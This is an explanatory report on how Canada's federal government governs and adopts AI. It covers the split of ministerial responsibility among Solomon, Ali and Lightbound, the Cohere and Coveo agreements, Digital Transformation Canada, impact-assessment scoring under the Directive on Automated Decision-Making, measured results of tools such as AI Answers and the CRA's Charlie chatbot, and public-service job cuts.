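# Evan Solomon and the adoption of AI in Canada's federal public service

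## Who directs AI adoption in the federal government, and Solomon's part in it

Evan Solomon, a former broadcaster, is Canada's first Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed him in May 2025. Since his first speech as minister, Solomon has argued that the federal government should use AI in its own work, preferably AI from Canadian companies. But two other ministers, Shafqat Ali and Joël Lightbound, are responsible for the rules departments follow when they adopt AI, for employing departments' staff, and for the organization that builds and buys their shared technology. Ali is the president of the Treasury Board, and Lightbound is the Minister of Government Transformation, Public Works and Procurement.

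The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that sets spending and management rules for federal departments. Its own department, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, does the daily work. According to the Government of Canada's *Transition 2024 Briefing Book*, the Board makes its rules through separate offices for personnel, information technology and finance. It also reviews departments' spending plans. As the employer of the core public administration, it decides the terms of employment and approves collective agreements with the unions that represent federal employees.

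All of these powers apply to AI. A department that wants a system to sort applications needs money and has to follow the Board's technology rules. If the system changes people's jobs, the Board negotiates with the union. The Secretariat is also responsible for the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service, the plan for AI inside departments from 2025 to 2027, which it published in March 2025, two months before Solomon took office.

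Solomon's own office is harder to assess. It works alongside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, and he is also responsible for the development agency for southern Ontario. Around the first anniversary of his appointment, his office told Global News that both his ministry and the larger department had AI experts on staff, but did not say how many. The only statute Global News identified as his responsibility is PIPEDA, the federal privacy law. It covers how companies handle personal information in the course of business, so it gives him no authority over how departments use AI.

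Solomon defers to others on many other issues. Global News reported that he referred questions about age limits for chatbots to the culture minister and questions about algorithmic pricing to the Competition Bureau. "I just try not to answer for another minister," he said. Carney's call for "deploying AI at scale" in government came in a mandate letter to cabinet ministers generally, according to BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses*. Most ministers with departments have far more staff and services to apply that instruction to than Solomon has.

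### From the first speech to the first agreements

At an event in Ottawa on June 10, 2025, Solomon said the government would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Ottawa will spend big to back Canadian AI, Solomon says*). The phrase has since come up mostly in arguments about whether Canada should regulate AI companies, but Solomon also said that the government would use Canadian-made AI in its own operations and encourage businesses to adopt the technology.

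In his first speech, Solomon said the Canada Revenue Agency or the immigration department could use chatbots to answer people's questions faster. Neither answers to him, so this was a suggestion to colleagues. He also named two Canadian companies he wanted to support with funding and government contracts: Cohere, a Toronto developer of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and Ada, which makes AI customer service agents.

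Solomon and Lightbound took the first formal step ten weeks later, on August 19, 2025, when they signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the purpose as exploring where AI could improve public service operations and building Canada's ability to use and export AI. Solomon described the work as groundwork for a more efficient and productive public service.

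The memorandum is non-binding, and Solomon's press secretary, Sofia Ouslis, told BetaKit that the government had awarded Cohere no contracts through it. According to Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa will look at Cohere's tools*, Ouslis said the two sides would explore what was possible, including "discussions around potential future testing or evaluation" of Cohere's products. Such discussions are still two or three steps short of public servants using the products. When a reporter asked what the work would involve, Solomon's spokesperson did not respond and Cohere's declined to give details, according to North Shore News' *Ottawa taps Cohere to work on use of AI in public service*. The government confirmed only that the agreement had no "financial component".

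The government published a news release at the signing, with statements from both ministers and from Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, and some facts about the company. The release names no department that would try the tools, no deadline, and no standard the tools would have to meet, so outsiders could not use it to judge a year later whether the memorandum had succeeded.

Cohere could still gain from the memorandum, even if no department ever adopts its product. Ouslis told BetaKit that when Canadian technology is being considered for public use, this helps the company's credibility abroad and supports exports. By that reasoning, the memorandum could help Cohere from the day it was signed. That is a reasonable aim for a minister whose job is to grow an industry, but it is a different aim from improving public services, and an announcement that helps the industry is weak evidence of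 better services.

The industry department's information technology unit was already testing an AI tool before the memorandum was signed, and the work did not depend on it. The tool, ParlBrief, transcribes and summarizes meetings of parliamentary committees. A department spokesperson told BetaKit that it drew on four different open-source models and proprietary services, including Command R+ from the Canadian company Cohere.

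The government signed a second memorandum on December 17, 2025, with Coveo, a Quebec company that sells search and other AI tools to large organizations. This time Shared Services Canada (the federal information technology department) and the industry department signed for the government. The backgrounder (Government of Canada, 2025) is more concrete than the Cohere release. It mentions enterprise search, personalized recommendations, and both generative and agentic AI. Generative AI produces text or an image on request, while agentic AI carries out a series of steps towards a goal, such as fetching data, formatting a report and sending it on for approval. Like the Cohere agreement, this one only sets up a framework for exploring such uses. In *Canada signs memorandum of understanding with Coveo to advance AI innovation* (Government of Canada, 2025), Solomon spoke of exploring how homegrown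 AI could help modernize government operations and strengthen "digital sovereignty", meaning less dependence on foreign technology.

In November 2026 The Logic reported that Conservatives were challenging the government to justify a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere. The investment does not show that departments have found Cohere's product useful, because investing in a supplier and using its product are separate decisions.

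### AI for All, and the difference between government and the economy

AI for All, Canada's national AI strategy, is the document most closely tied to Solomon. He had promised it for the first quarter of 2026, and the government launched it on June 4. Most of its measures are for the country at large, such as literacy courses, a public supercomputer, job placements for young people, and new privacy and online safety laws.

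Two commitments concern the government's own conduct. It is to lead by example in adopting AI responsibly, and to use federal purchasing to act as an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI companies, meaning a large, dependable early buyer whose orders help a young firm grow and win other customers. The Prime Minister's launch release also lists government services among the priority sectors for AI, but in a passage about helping small and medium-sized businesses.

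The strategy's headline targets are for the economy. The release promises to raise AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and it aims for $200 billion in additional growth and 250,000 new AI-related jobs over five years. It sets no comparable target for federal departments, such as a share of services using AI, hours saved or the amount of Canadian AI bought. A rise in the adoption rate would therefore not show whether the public service had changed.

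When Solomon talks about AI adoption at length, he usually means adoption by citizens and companies. In *Q&A* (2026), a July interview with BetaKit, he defended the government's push by comparing AI to rural broadband and the public broadcaster, which Ottawa spread so that nobody would go without. His statement at the launch of AI for All was about giving people confidence and helping businesses. His remarks about the public service are shorter and, apart from the chatbots of June 2025, refer only generally to efficiency, productivity, modernization and better delivery.

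When Global News asked Solomon's office for a list of his first-year accomplishments, the office cited international agreements and $417 million in investments in business adoption of AI, research initiatives and quantum computing. It did not cite any improvement to a federal service. Brian McQuinn, who co-directs a research centre on AI and conflict at the University of Regina, called Solomon "a really good cheerleader" for AI as a public good, and said that such a champion was necessary but not sufficient. That seems about right for government use, since Solomon has promoted AI publicly and signed agreements, but other people have to adopt it.

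### Digital Transformation Canada

Most of that work now falls to Digital Transformation Canada, which comes under Lightbound, not Solomon. The Liberals proposed it in their 2025 election platform as an Office of Digital Transformation, and Budget 2025 confirmed it that November. Global Government Forum's *Canada Budget sets out plans to modernise government* reports that the finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave it the mission of leading AI adoption across government, with a focus on "made-in-Canada sovereign AI tools". Carney launched it under its current name on September 3, 2026. Its chief executive is Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google who later led his venture capital firm's investment in Cohere.

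The new body is a merger. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026) lists what goes into it:

- Shared Services Canada, which runs much of the government's information technology.
- The Canadian Digital Service, a small team that designs and builds online services, from Employment and Social Development Canada.
- Selected functions from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the government's central buyer.
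- Selected functions from the Treasury Board Secretariat.

Shared Services Canada is by far the largest piece. A Policy Options article about an earlier reorganization in 2021 put its budget at $2 billion and its staff at more than 7,000. The last item on the list is the least clear because the release does not name the functions that will leave the Secretariat. If they are teams that run software, the Treasury Board will still control the rules. If they include the people who write technology policy, Lightbound's organization will both make the rules for AI and build the systems subject to them.

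Carney gave the organization three priorities: to spread shared tools across departments, so that they stop paying separately for the same thing; to give public servants more modern and secure tools and cut their administrative burden; and to use federal purchasing to help Canadian digital and AI companies test and sell their products. In *Ottawa taps Patrick Pichette to lead new digital transformation agency*, Hemmadi (2026) described this work as including a common AI and digital toolkit for the whole public service.

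These priorities can conflict. The cheapest or best tool for 100,000 public servants may be American, and buying it would serve the first two aims but fail the third, while buying a Canadian tool that still needs work would do the reverse. The release does not rank the priorities, so Pichette and Lightbound will have to decide which matter most in each contract. Explaining those decisions would help outsiders a good deal.

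The organization will also run a fellowship programme that brings private-sector specialists into government for short assignments. The stated aim is for fellows to pass on their knowledge so that public servants can better evaluate, buy and run new technology themselves, and the government depends less on outside advice.

Reports of the programme's cost differ. Pringle (2026), in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service*, put it at $17.6 million over five years, on the day of Budget 2026. A week later, Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, an analysis for the Canadian Shield Institute, put it at $21.8 million without giving a period. The figures may cover different years or items, but neither Pringle nor Osborne explains the difference. Pringle's figure is safer to use for now because it comes with a time span. The difference matters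 little for judging the programme's scale. A budget of $17.6 million over five years is about $3.5 million a year, which would pay for 17 or 18 fellows at a time if each cost $200,000 a year (a figure assumed for illustration).

The larger sum in Budget 2026 is the Government Transformation Fund, which provides $1 billion over five years to speed up information technology projects that improve services or make the public service more productive. Pringle introduced it as money to adopt AI, but the budget's purpose for it, as Pringle goes on to describe it, is broader. Replacing an old payment system could qualify without involving any AI, so counting the whole $1 billion as AI spending probably overstates the amount.

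Spread evenly, the fund comes to $200 million a year, or about a tenth of what Shared Services Canada alone was spending in 2021. That is enough to advance a few large projects but not to rebuild the government's systems. Osborne noted that the government had given no further details about which projects it might pay for. She worries that the money could go to renting more foreign services as easily as to building digital infrastructure in-house with Canadian providers, and that "digital transformation" describes both. Until the government publishes a list of projects with expected results, the fund shows only what the government intends to do.

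Budget 2026 also promised a Digital Transformation Canada Act. As of November 5, when Pringle reported on the plan, the government had not introduced it. The launch left open whether departments must use the shared tools, which powers move from the Treasury Board, and what the organization must report to Parliament. The bill would be the natural place to settle these questions.

### Central delivery and divided responsibility

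The main argument for centralizing delivery is that it avoids duplicate work. Many departments need to search documents, summarize them and answer routine questions. If each buys its own system, each must run its own security review and negotiate its own price, and departments may not learn from one another. A central team can do this work once and negotiate for all of them. Governance Matters (2026), in *Implementing AI in Government*, a newsletter on public administration, supported the merger for these reasons, calling the earlier arrangement "a rather unwieldy host of digital players".

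The same newsletter warned that changing the structure of government does not guarantee a change in what it delivers. GovInsider's *What it takes for the new Digital Transformation Canada* argues that the logic is sound on paper, but that reorganizations cost money, distract leaders and leave teams uncertain for months. The timing makes this worse, because Pichette has to combine staff from several departments while the government is shrinking the public service. The first year could easily produce more reorganization than working tools, but slow early results would not by themselves show that the merger was a mistake.

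The other complaint is that three ministers share responsibility for AI and none of them is in charge of it. Wendy Wong, a University of British Columbia professor who studies AI and human rights, told Global News that Solomon "should be the point person" on everything to do with AI, not only its economic potential. His title could lead the public to think he already has that role.

Joyce Murray, minister of digital government until 2021, oversaw Shared Services Canada and the government's Chief Information Officer, while Solomon oversees neither. Even with both, Policy Options reported, Murray did not control contracting decisions on major modernization projects, and the Treasury Board held most of the powers needed to push reform. If Murray's portfolio was too weak to force change, Solomon's is unlikely to do so.

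The 2026 arrangement fixes one of Murray's two problems. Lightbound is responsible for both delivery and purchasing, so when a shared AI tool is late or does not work, Parliament can question one minister about how the government built or bought it. The second problem remains because the Treasury Board still controls the rules and the terms of employment.

There is a decent case for keeping the Treasury Board as a separate rule-maker. An organization under pressure to spread AI quickly is badly placed to decide how much testing AI needs, and a separate rule-maker can refuse. The Treasury Board can do this only if it keeps enough technical staff to understand what it is refusing, so it also matters which functions leave the Secretariat. The Secretariat's summary of its 2026–27 plan still lists "leading digital government transformation" among its responsibilities, which is very close to the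 job Carney gave Digital Transformation Canada in September.

So the complaint is partly right. Dividing rules from delivery is defensible. Having two organizations that both claim to lead the transformation, and a third minister who speaks for AI in public, makes it easy for each to point at the others when results are poor. The government could remove much of the confusion cheaply, by stating in the coming Act who leads and who checks. For the time being, the division looks like this:

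| Task | Minister who answers for it | Main instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI in departments | Shafqat Ali | Treasury Board policies and the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service |
| Delivery of shared tools | Joël Lightbound | Digital Transformation Canada |
| Purchasing | Joël Lightbound | Public Services and Procurement Canada, and Digital Transformation Canada for technology |
| Promotion of AI and of Canadian AI companies | Evan Solomon | AI for All and agreements with companies |
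| Staffing and terms of employment | Shafqat Ali | The Treasury Board as employer; Lightbound's organization runs the fellowships |

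## How a department puts an AI system into use

Departments do most of the work of adopting AI. They choose the task, run the system and deal with its mistakes. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* sets out what the Treasury Board Secretariat expects of them. Its aims are better services, a more efficient workplace, protection of people and national interests, and faster scientific discovery. The strategy groups its actions under four priorities, and the government has since added an update on the first year.

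| Priority | Main actions promised | Reported after the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Central AI capacity | A centre of expertise, shared computing and models, and a "lighthouse" project for other departments to learn from | The Secretariat acting as a hub; a marketplace of approved models in development; GCtranslate as the lighthouse project |
| Policy, legislation and governance | Common risk rules, an ethics review board, and a requirement that each department name three problems AI might solve | A revised Directive on Automated Decision-Making; 14 AI safety research projects at the National Research Council |
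| Talent and training | A training plan, a benchmark of existing skills, and a recruitment plan | More than 15 new or updated training products; over 31,000 employees registered for basic courses |
| Engagement, transparency and value | A public register, measures of cost and benefit, and consultation | The AI Register, launched in November 2025; examples of tools in departments |

GCtranslate, the Translation Bureau's machine translation tool, has expanded fastest. It started inside one department in June 2025 and reached seven institutions that September. On April 29, 2026, the government began extending it to 43 institutions with about 270,000 users, and it plans to finish by April 2027. These figures measure access to the tool, not translation quality or time saved.

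Other actions are further behind. The update describes the Secretariat's hub as groundwork for a more formal centre of expertise, and the marketplace still needs sustained funding. It mentions no ethics review board and gives no count of departments that have named their three problems. The government had also promised indicators of what AI projects cost, what they save and how they improve services. The update instead offers selected examples, which are a poor basis for judging whether the strategy is working.

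The strategy set few deadlines, so missed ones are hard to find. It left timelines to a later implementation plan and is due for renewal in 2027. To explain slow progress, the government says that rigid procurement and limited computing capacity delayed some projects, and that mandatory registration and review improved oversight but gave project teams more work.

### Choosing a task and checking the data

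The strategy asks departments to "think AI", meaning to consider AI before conventional software or more staff. The danger is that a department will start with a tool and then look for a problem.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's AI assistant project is for its compensation advisors, the employees who sort out federal workers' pay. The Phoenix payroll system had left them with a large backlog of cases. In October 2023 the department began asking the advisors what slowed them down, according to its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for the project. Their main complaint was the time they spent looking up information by hand. This gave the project a narrow task, finding the relevant rule and checking a case against it, and an obvious thing to measure, the time an advisor spends on each case.

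The department then limited the first version to "acting" cases more than a year old. Acting cases arise when an employee temporarily fills a higher-paid job. The assistant compares the employee's data with collective agreements and approved procedures, points out mismatches and shows the steps behind each recommendation. The advisor makes the decision and can correct the analysis.

A team also has to establish early whether it may use the data. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* advises teams to ask the department's privacy office whether the system will handle personal information, whether existing privacy assessments cover that use, and which privacy clauses a supplier's contract needs. The team must consult departmental lawyers at the concept stage, before it builds or buys anything. Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs Employment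 Insurance and public pensions, has made such checks routine by requiring every AI project to go through intake, review and registration.

### Which rules apply

The strictest rules are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, and many federal AI tools fall outside it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five conditions that a system must meet to be covered:

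- A department subject to the directive uses it. About 97 institutions are.
- The department developed, bought or significantly changed it after April 1, 2020.
- It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgment, and does more than apply a fixed rule such as a minimum age.
- It is in real use. A pilot counts if its output contributes to decisions about real people.

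An assistant that helps an employee draft a memo or summarize a news article does not meet the third condition. Security, privacy and information rules still apply to it, and the Secretariat has a separate guide on generative AI. Staff preparing the strategy, for example, used Microsoft Copilot, an approved tool, to summarize research and draft text. They removed names before entering material, reviewed the output, and labelled the results as AI-assisted.

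A public chatbot that directs people to government web pages is also outside the directive because it does not decide anyone's claim. It can still harm people by giving them the wrong deadline.

A system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial is covered, even if an official always makes the final decision. A system that only summarizes a client's file for the official is also covered. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) concerns such a tool, for officers who rule on employers' requests to hire temporary foreign workers. The tool gathers the employer's address, the wage on offer and any compliance problems into a short report. The department says that the tool does not approve or deny requests and that officers must check the underlying records themselves. Completing the assessment was still sensible, because a summary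 that leaves out a compliance problem can change a decision, just as a bad recommendation can.

Whether the directive applies therefore depends on the use rather than the software. An employee could summarize a news article and a claimant's file with the same general assistant, and only the claimant's file would raise the question of whether the directive applies. A project team might not notice, so compliance depends a good deal on employees knowing which uses the directive covers.

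The directive does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because the statute that created the agency excludes it. A spokesperson told Rana (2026, *The CRA says it’s using AI*) that the agency uses 19 AI systems, including a generative chatbot. The agency says it does not use AI to make decisions on personal tax returns.

### Scoring the risk

A department must fill in a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment for each covered system, first at the start of design and again before launch, and must publish the second version. The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77.

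The risk answers add up to a raw score. The tool deducts 15 per cent from that score only if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available safeguard points (62 of the 77). The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The score bands below come from the current tool, and the duties come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat has since revised the directive to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials.

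| Impact level | Score | Outside peer review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | No | The system or an official | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Yes | The system or an official | None |
| III (high) | 51–75% | Yes | An official only | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | Yes | An official only | The Treasury Board |

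The pay assistant had a raw score of 54 and a safeguard score of 38. That was enough for the deduction, which took 8 points off (54 × 0.85 = 45.9, rounded to 46), and the result was Level II. At that level the department had to:

- have at least one qualified outside expert review the system, and publish the review or a plain summary of it;
- analyze its effects by gender and other identity factors;
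- tell the people affected, in plain language, that it was using automation;
- explain any decision that denied a benefit or service, including the system's role in it and how to challenge it;
- give staff documentation on how the system works.

The project's Level II score would have allowed the system to decide pay cases without a person. The department chose to keep an advisor in charge of every case, which is the most important human check in the project.

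The pay team used an older version of the questionnaire, whose points do not convert to today's scale. Comparing raw points can be misleading, as two Employment Insurance assessments show. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* give one system used in recalculating claims 30 points and Level I, with no peer review or public notice required. The results for a related system give it only 27 points but the higher Level II, probably because the two teams filled in different versions of the questionnaire.

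On the current scale, the deduction can change which requirements apply to a system. Suppose a benefit system has a raw score of 90. That is 53 per cent of 169, or Level III, so an official must make the final decision and the deputy head must approve the system. If the department earns 62 safeguard points, the score falls to 76.5, which is 45 per cent and Level II, and neither requirement applies. Any system with a raw score from 86 to 99 can drop a level in the same way. There is a case for rewarding departments that take precautions, but in this range the reward allows them to remove one of the most important safeguards.

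The score also depends on the department's own answers, which can understate the risk. The pay team said that its clients were particularly vulnerable, yet rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact". Its explanation mentioned cost savings and faster service, but not what a wrong pay calculation might cost an employee. The current instructions also tell teams that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the team gets no credit, but for questions about risk it means that not knowing the answer lowers the score. Peer reviewers could catch such answers, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires a review only from Level II up, so a system that its department underrates as Level I does not need one.

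### Building, testing and monitoring

Departments can build a system, buy one or combine the two. Shared Services Canada has set up a framework agreement for buying generative AI, and under the strategy, departments should support Canadian suppliers where possible. If a department licenses proprietary software for a covered system, the 2023 directive requires the government to keep the right to test it and to let outsiders audit it. A department that signs a contract without that right may be unable to explain a decision that a citizen challenges.

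Despite the preference for Canadian suppliers, AI Answers, a chatbot for the whole Canada.ca website, used an American model in its trials. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, accessed through Microsoft's cloud service in Canada. The chatbot's developers say its design does not depend on any one model, so they could in principle switch to a Canadian one.

The directive requires a department to test a covered system's data and model before launch for bias and other flaws that could make its results unfair. Training requirements rise with the impact level, from documentation at Level II to courses at Level III and recurring courses at Level IV. After launch, the department must monitor results on a schedule, publish information on how well the system works, and update the assessment when the system's function or scope changes. For example, a tool that summarized files needs an updated assessment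 if it begins to recommend decisions, even if the software is nearly the same.

### What the tools have achieved

AI Answers has the best-documented results of any tool described here. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) ran three public trials between June 2025 and January 2026, in which visitors to government web pages asked 7,851 questions. Subject experts graded a sample of the answers. Accuracy was 94 per cent in the first trial, 95 per cent in the second and 96.7 per cent in the third. Accuracy in French was within one percentage point of accuracy in English in the first and third trials.

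The second and third figures are based on good-sized samples of 994 and 1,155 questions, although AI graded 174 of the 1,155. The first figure is less reliable because the office says in one place that experts graded 800 questions from that trial and in another that they graded 13 per cent, which would be about 230. The graders came from the office and its partner departments, which had an interest in the result.

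In the second trial, 95 per cent of answers passed as accurate, but only 80.5 per cent were fully correct and useful. Positive feedback fell from 88 per cent in the first trial to 77 per cent in the second and 65 per cent in the third, while measured accuracy rose. The office points out that the third trial covered more complex topics, which may explain the drop. People may also have wanted more than a correct answer with a link to a general page, since imprecise links were the graders' most common complaint. Among people who left feedback in the first trial, 22 per cent said they no longer needed to call or visit an office. That is encouraging, but it is a self-selected group's report, not a measured fall in calls.

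When partner departments looked into confusing answers during the trials, they found errors on their own web pages, including outdated instructions for submitting forms to Service Canada. Those errors had presumably been misleading human readers too.

The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot, Charlie, did much worse in a much smaller test. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) reports that auditors asked it six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, while other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Charlie was a rule-based system at the time, as CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) notes, and unlike ChatGPT, it did not compose new answers.

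Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy. Even if the auditors had drawn them at random, two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy rate anywhere from about 4 to 78 per cent. But Charlie failed on ordinary questions that free tools could answer, which was reason enough to replace it.

Charlie is also hard to compare with the agency's human agents, whose accuracy varied with the type of question. In 167 calls, auditors got accurate answers to 17 per cent of their general questions about individual taxes, 54 per cent of those about business taxes and 56 per cent of those about benefits. In a sample of recorded calls, 93 per cent of agents' answers to questions about callers' own individual tax accounts were accurate. Agents could open those accounts, but Charlie could not. Only about a fifth of the calls that agents answered were general enough for such a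 chatbot, so even a perfect one would leave most calls to agents.

In November 2025, a month after the audit, the agency turned Charlie into a generative chatbot. The work must have begun before the audit, so the audit probably did not cause the change. The agency put the new version's accuracy at about 90 per cent in tests before release, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), compared with a threshold of 70 per cent at one stage of the old version. It said it could not give an exact number of correct answers in real use without reviewing every transcript. But a random sample of 1,000 answers would be enough to estimate the accuracy rate to within about two percentage points, and the AI Answers team graded samples of that size.

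Charlie has cost more than $18 million since 2018–19, mostly for salaries, and had received over 18 million questions by late 2025, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). That is about a dollar a question. The generative version handled more than 657,000 questions in 445,000 sessions during the 2026 tax season, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026). The agency says users found answers to these questions. If the chatbot was as accurate as it had been in testing, about 66,000 of the answers were wrong.

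The pay assistant's one measured benefit is time saved on acting cases. Public Services and Procurement Canada reported that advisors spent an average of 22 per cent less time on these cases, but it did not give the number of cases or a comparison group. Later evidence is more about capacity than results. According to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), the assistant had reached 14.38 per cent of the capacity planned for June 2026, when the department expected it to support 160,000 transactions.

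The number of pay cases more than a year old fell by 76,000 in the year to October 2025, to 130,000. The government credits staff effort, simpler procedures and new tools, so the assistant's contribution is unclear from this figure. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2026), however, found limited progress on the total backlog, which still stood at over 233,000 transactions at the end of September 2025.

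Two older systems have let departments handle far more work. Transport Canada now screens cargo on all inbound flights, up from 6 per cent, and checks ten times as many shipments per hour. Immigration officials have used AI models to speed up more than 7 million routine applications. The strategy does not report how many dangerous shipments the cargo system misses or how often the immigration models sort an application wrongly.

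For the AI assistants employees use at their desks, the strategy and its update mostly report usage. More than 13,000 employees at Employment and Social Development Canada sent over 2 million prompts to its EVA Chat in the first year, or about three per person per week. The government cites this as evidence of productivity, but usage figures don't show whether the prompts saved or wasted time. For CANChat, Shared Services Canada's in-house alternative to commercial chatbots, the two documents describe features and plans but give no figures for accuracy or time saved. The only figure for time saved with Copilot comes from the team that wrote the strategy. The team estimated that Copilot and the AI features in Microsoft Teams had saved its analysts about three weeks of work, but did not explain how it arrived at the estimate.

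## AI, the spending review and job cuts

The government began counting on savings from new technology before it had much evidence of what its AI tools saved. In 2025 it launched the Comprehensive Expenditure Review, asking every minister to look for programs that were missing their goals, duplicating other work or straying from the federal role. Most departments had to find savings of up to 15 per cent over three years, while National Defence, the RCMP, the border agency and several others had a target of 2 per cent. In November 2025 the government announced that the review would save $9 billion in 2026–27, rising to $13 billion a year by 2028–29.

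The Government of Canada's *Budget 2025* (2025) proposed to make government more productive by "rightsizing, cutting red tape and wasteful spending, and adopting AI at ...". More than half of the spending review's savings, $25.2 billion over four years, come under the heading "Modernising Government Operations". The heading includes new technology, but much of the savings have nothing to do with it. The RCMP and Veterans Affairs account for $10.3 billion, mainly because the government will pay less for medical cannabis and change how it adjusts some pensions for inflation. The heading also covers travel, training and consultants.

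The breakdown by organization in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive expenditure review* (2025), an annex to the budget, makes it possible to check what departments expected from AI. Three of them show the pattern:

| Department | Plan for AI, in the budget or its annex | "Modernising" savings in 2028–29 | All savings in 2028–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment and Social Development | "increase its use of artificial intelligence to streamline and automate internal processes" | $101.7 million | $780.5 million |
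| Justice | "integrate AI, advanced analytics and automation tools" | $43.5 million | $43.5 million |
| Transport | "use AI and automation to optimise back-office activities" | $86.2 million | $384.2 million |

None of the three departments gives a dollar figure for AI. Employment and Social Development lists AI under the same heading as smaller offices, fewer consultants and less travel, so AI could save at most $101.7 million there, and probably far less. Transport's entry in the annex mentions "advanced technology and automation" but not AI. The upper limits for all three departments add up to $231 million, less than 2 per cent of the review's annual savings.

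The Canada Revenue Agency comes closest to putting a dollar figure on the gains from AI. It expects to gain $1.1 billion a year from 2028–29 by strengthening tax compliance and debt collection, partly with AI. But this money would come largely from collecting more tax, and the agency plans to fund the work by reinvesting some of its other savings. It also estimates that automating part of its risk scoring will halve repetitive tasks, but that system is not yet fully in place.

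AI may matter more in later spending reviews. The government set a target of another $7.75 billion in savings over three years starting in 2027–28, and named the spread of AI in the public service as one theme for future reviews.

### How much of the cut has already happened

Two figures for the job cuts are in circulation, 40,000 and 28,000, and they overlap. As BNN Bloomberg's *federal government to cut another 28000 public service jobs by 2029* (2025) explains, the larger one starts from the peak of March 2024 and the smaller one from March 2025. Both end at the same target, about 330,000 employees by the end of 2028–29. The Treasury Board Secretariat's counts, which Pringle (2026), in *Size of federal public service drops by 12,600 jobs*, reported, show how far the government had got:

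| Date | Employees | Change from the previous row | Share of the planned cut completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 (peak) | 367,772 | – | 0% |
| March 2025 | 357,965 | −9,807 | 26% |
| March 2026 | 345,282 | −12,683 | 60% |
| March 2029 (target) | 330,000 | −15,282 | 100% |

The government plans to cut 37,772 jobs, which it rounds up to 40,000. By March 2026 it had cut 22,490 of them. To reach the target, it would need to cut about 5,100 a year for three more years, well under half the pace of 2025–26. So its claim in Budget 2026 to be "on track", which Pringle reported, is sound as far as the number of jobs goes.

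The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who examines government finances for Parliament, similarly estimated that there were 344,970 employees in the second quarter of 2026, down 6.5 per cent in two years, according to The Canadian Press' *Federal public service has lost 23,000 staffers in two years* (2026).

The losses are uneven across departments. In 2025–26 the Canada Revenue Agency lost 3,725 employees and Employment and Social Development Canada lost more than 3,600, together over half of the total. Both deal directly with large numbers of people. National Defence grew by about 2,700 in the same year.

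### How people have left

Permanent employees account for only a third of the reduction in staff over two years. The budget office's figures show 7,880 fewer permanent employees, 9,809 fewer term employees, 3,203 fewer students and 2,889 fewer casual workers. The drop in term employees is probably largely due to contracts running out, although some people may have moved into permanent posts.

The Treasury Board Secretariat publishes more detail on cuts from the spending review, but only for the core public administration, which excludes the tax agency. The Government of Canada's *Workforce reductions in the federal public service* shows the cuts as of October 14, 2026. It does not include early retirements, so the early retirement figures in the table below come from The Canadian Press.

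| Route out | Latest figure | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Attrition and vacant posts | 8,334 non-executive posts to go without a formal adjustment process | Posts that were empty or that departments expect to empty |
| Early retirement | 10,006 applications, of which more than 9,400 met the criteria | Retirements can run until January 20, 2027 |
| Voluntary departure | 2,555 employees accepted | These people had permanent jobs and volunteered to leave |
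| Selection for layoff | 479 employees not retained, 1,560 still in the process | Some of the 479 may still find other federal jobs |

These figures cover different groups and periods, so they can't be added together. They do show that few permanent employees had lost their jobs against their will by October. Early retirement may account for much of the remaining cut. If all 9,400 eligible applicants left after March 2026 and nobody replaced them, their departures would make up about three-fifths of it.

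The Liberals campaigned on reducing staff through attrition alone, but the budget departed from this, according to paNOW's *Budget pledges to cut 40,000 jobs from public service by 2029* (2025). The government now says it will rely on attrition and voluntary departures "to the greatest extent possible".

### Whether AI permits a smaller workforce

In the budget, the government said that a smaller public service using better tools such as AI would still deliver the services Canadians depend on. For that to be true, the tools must save staff time, the time saved must make it possible to cut posts without worsening service, and the cuts must come after the tools are working.

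There is some evidence that the tools save time, including the pay assistant's 22 per cent saving on acting cases. Statistics Canada says in its spending review entry that its earlier investments in AI and automation have improved efficiency, but it gives no figure. Staff have to check what the tools produce, and the time they spend correcting a summary or a translation reduces the saving.

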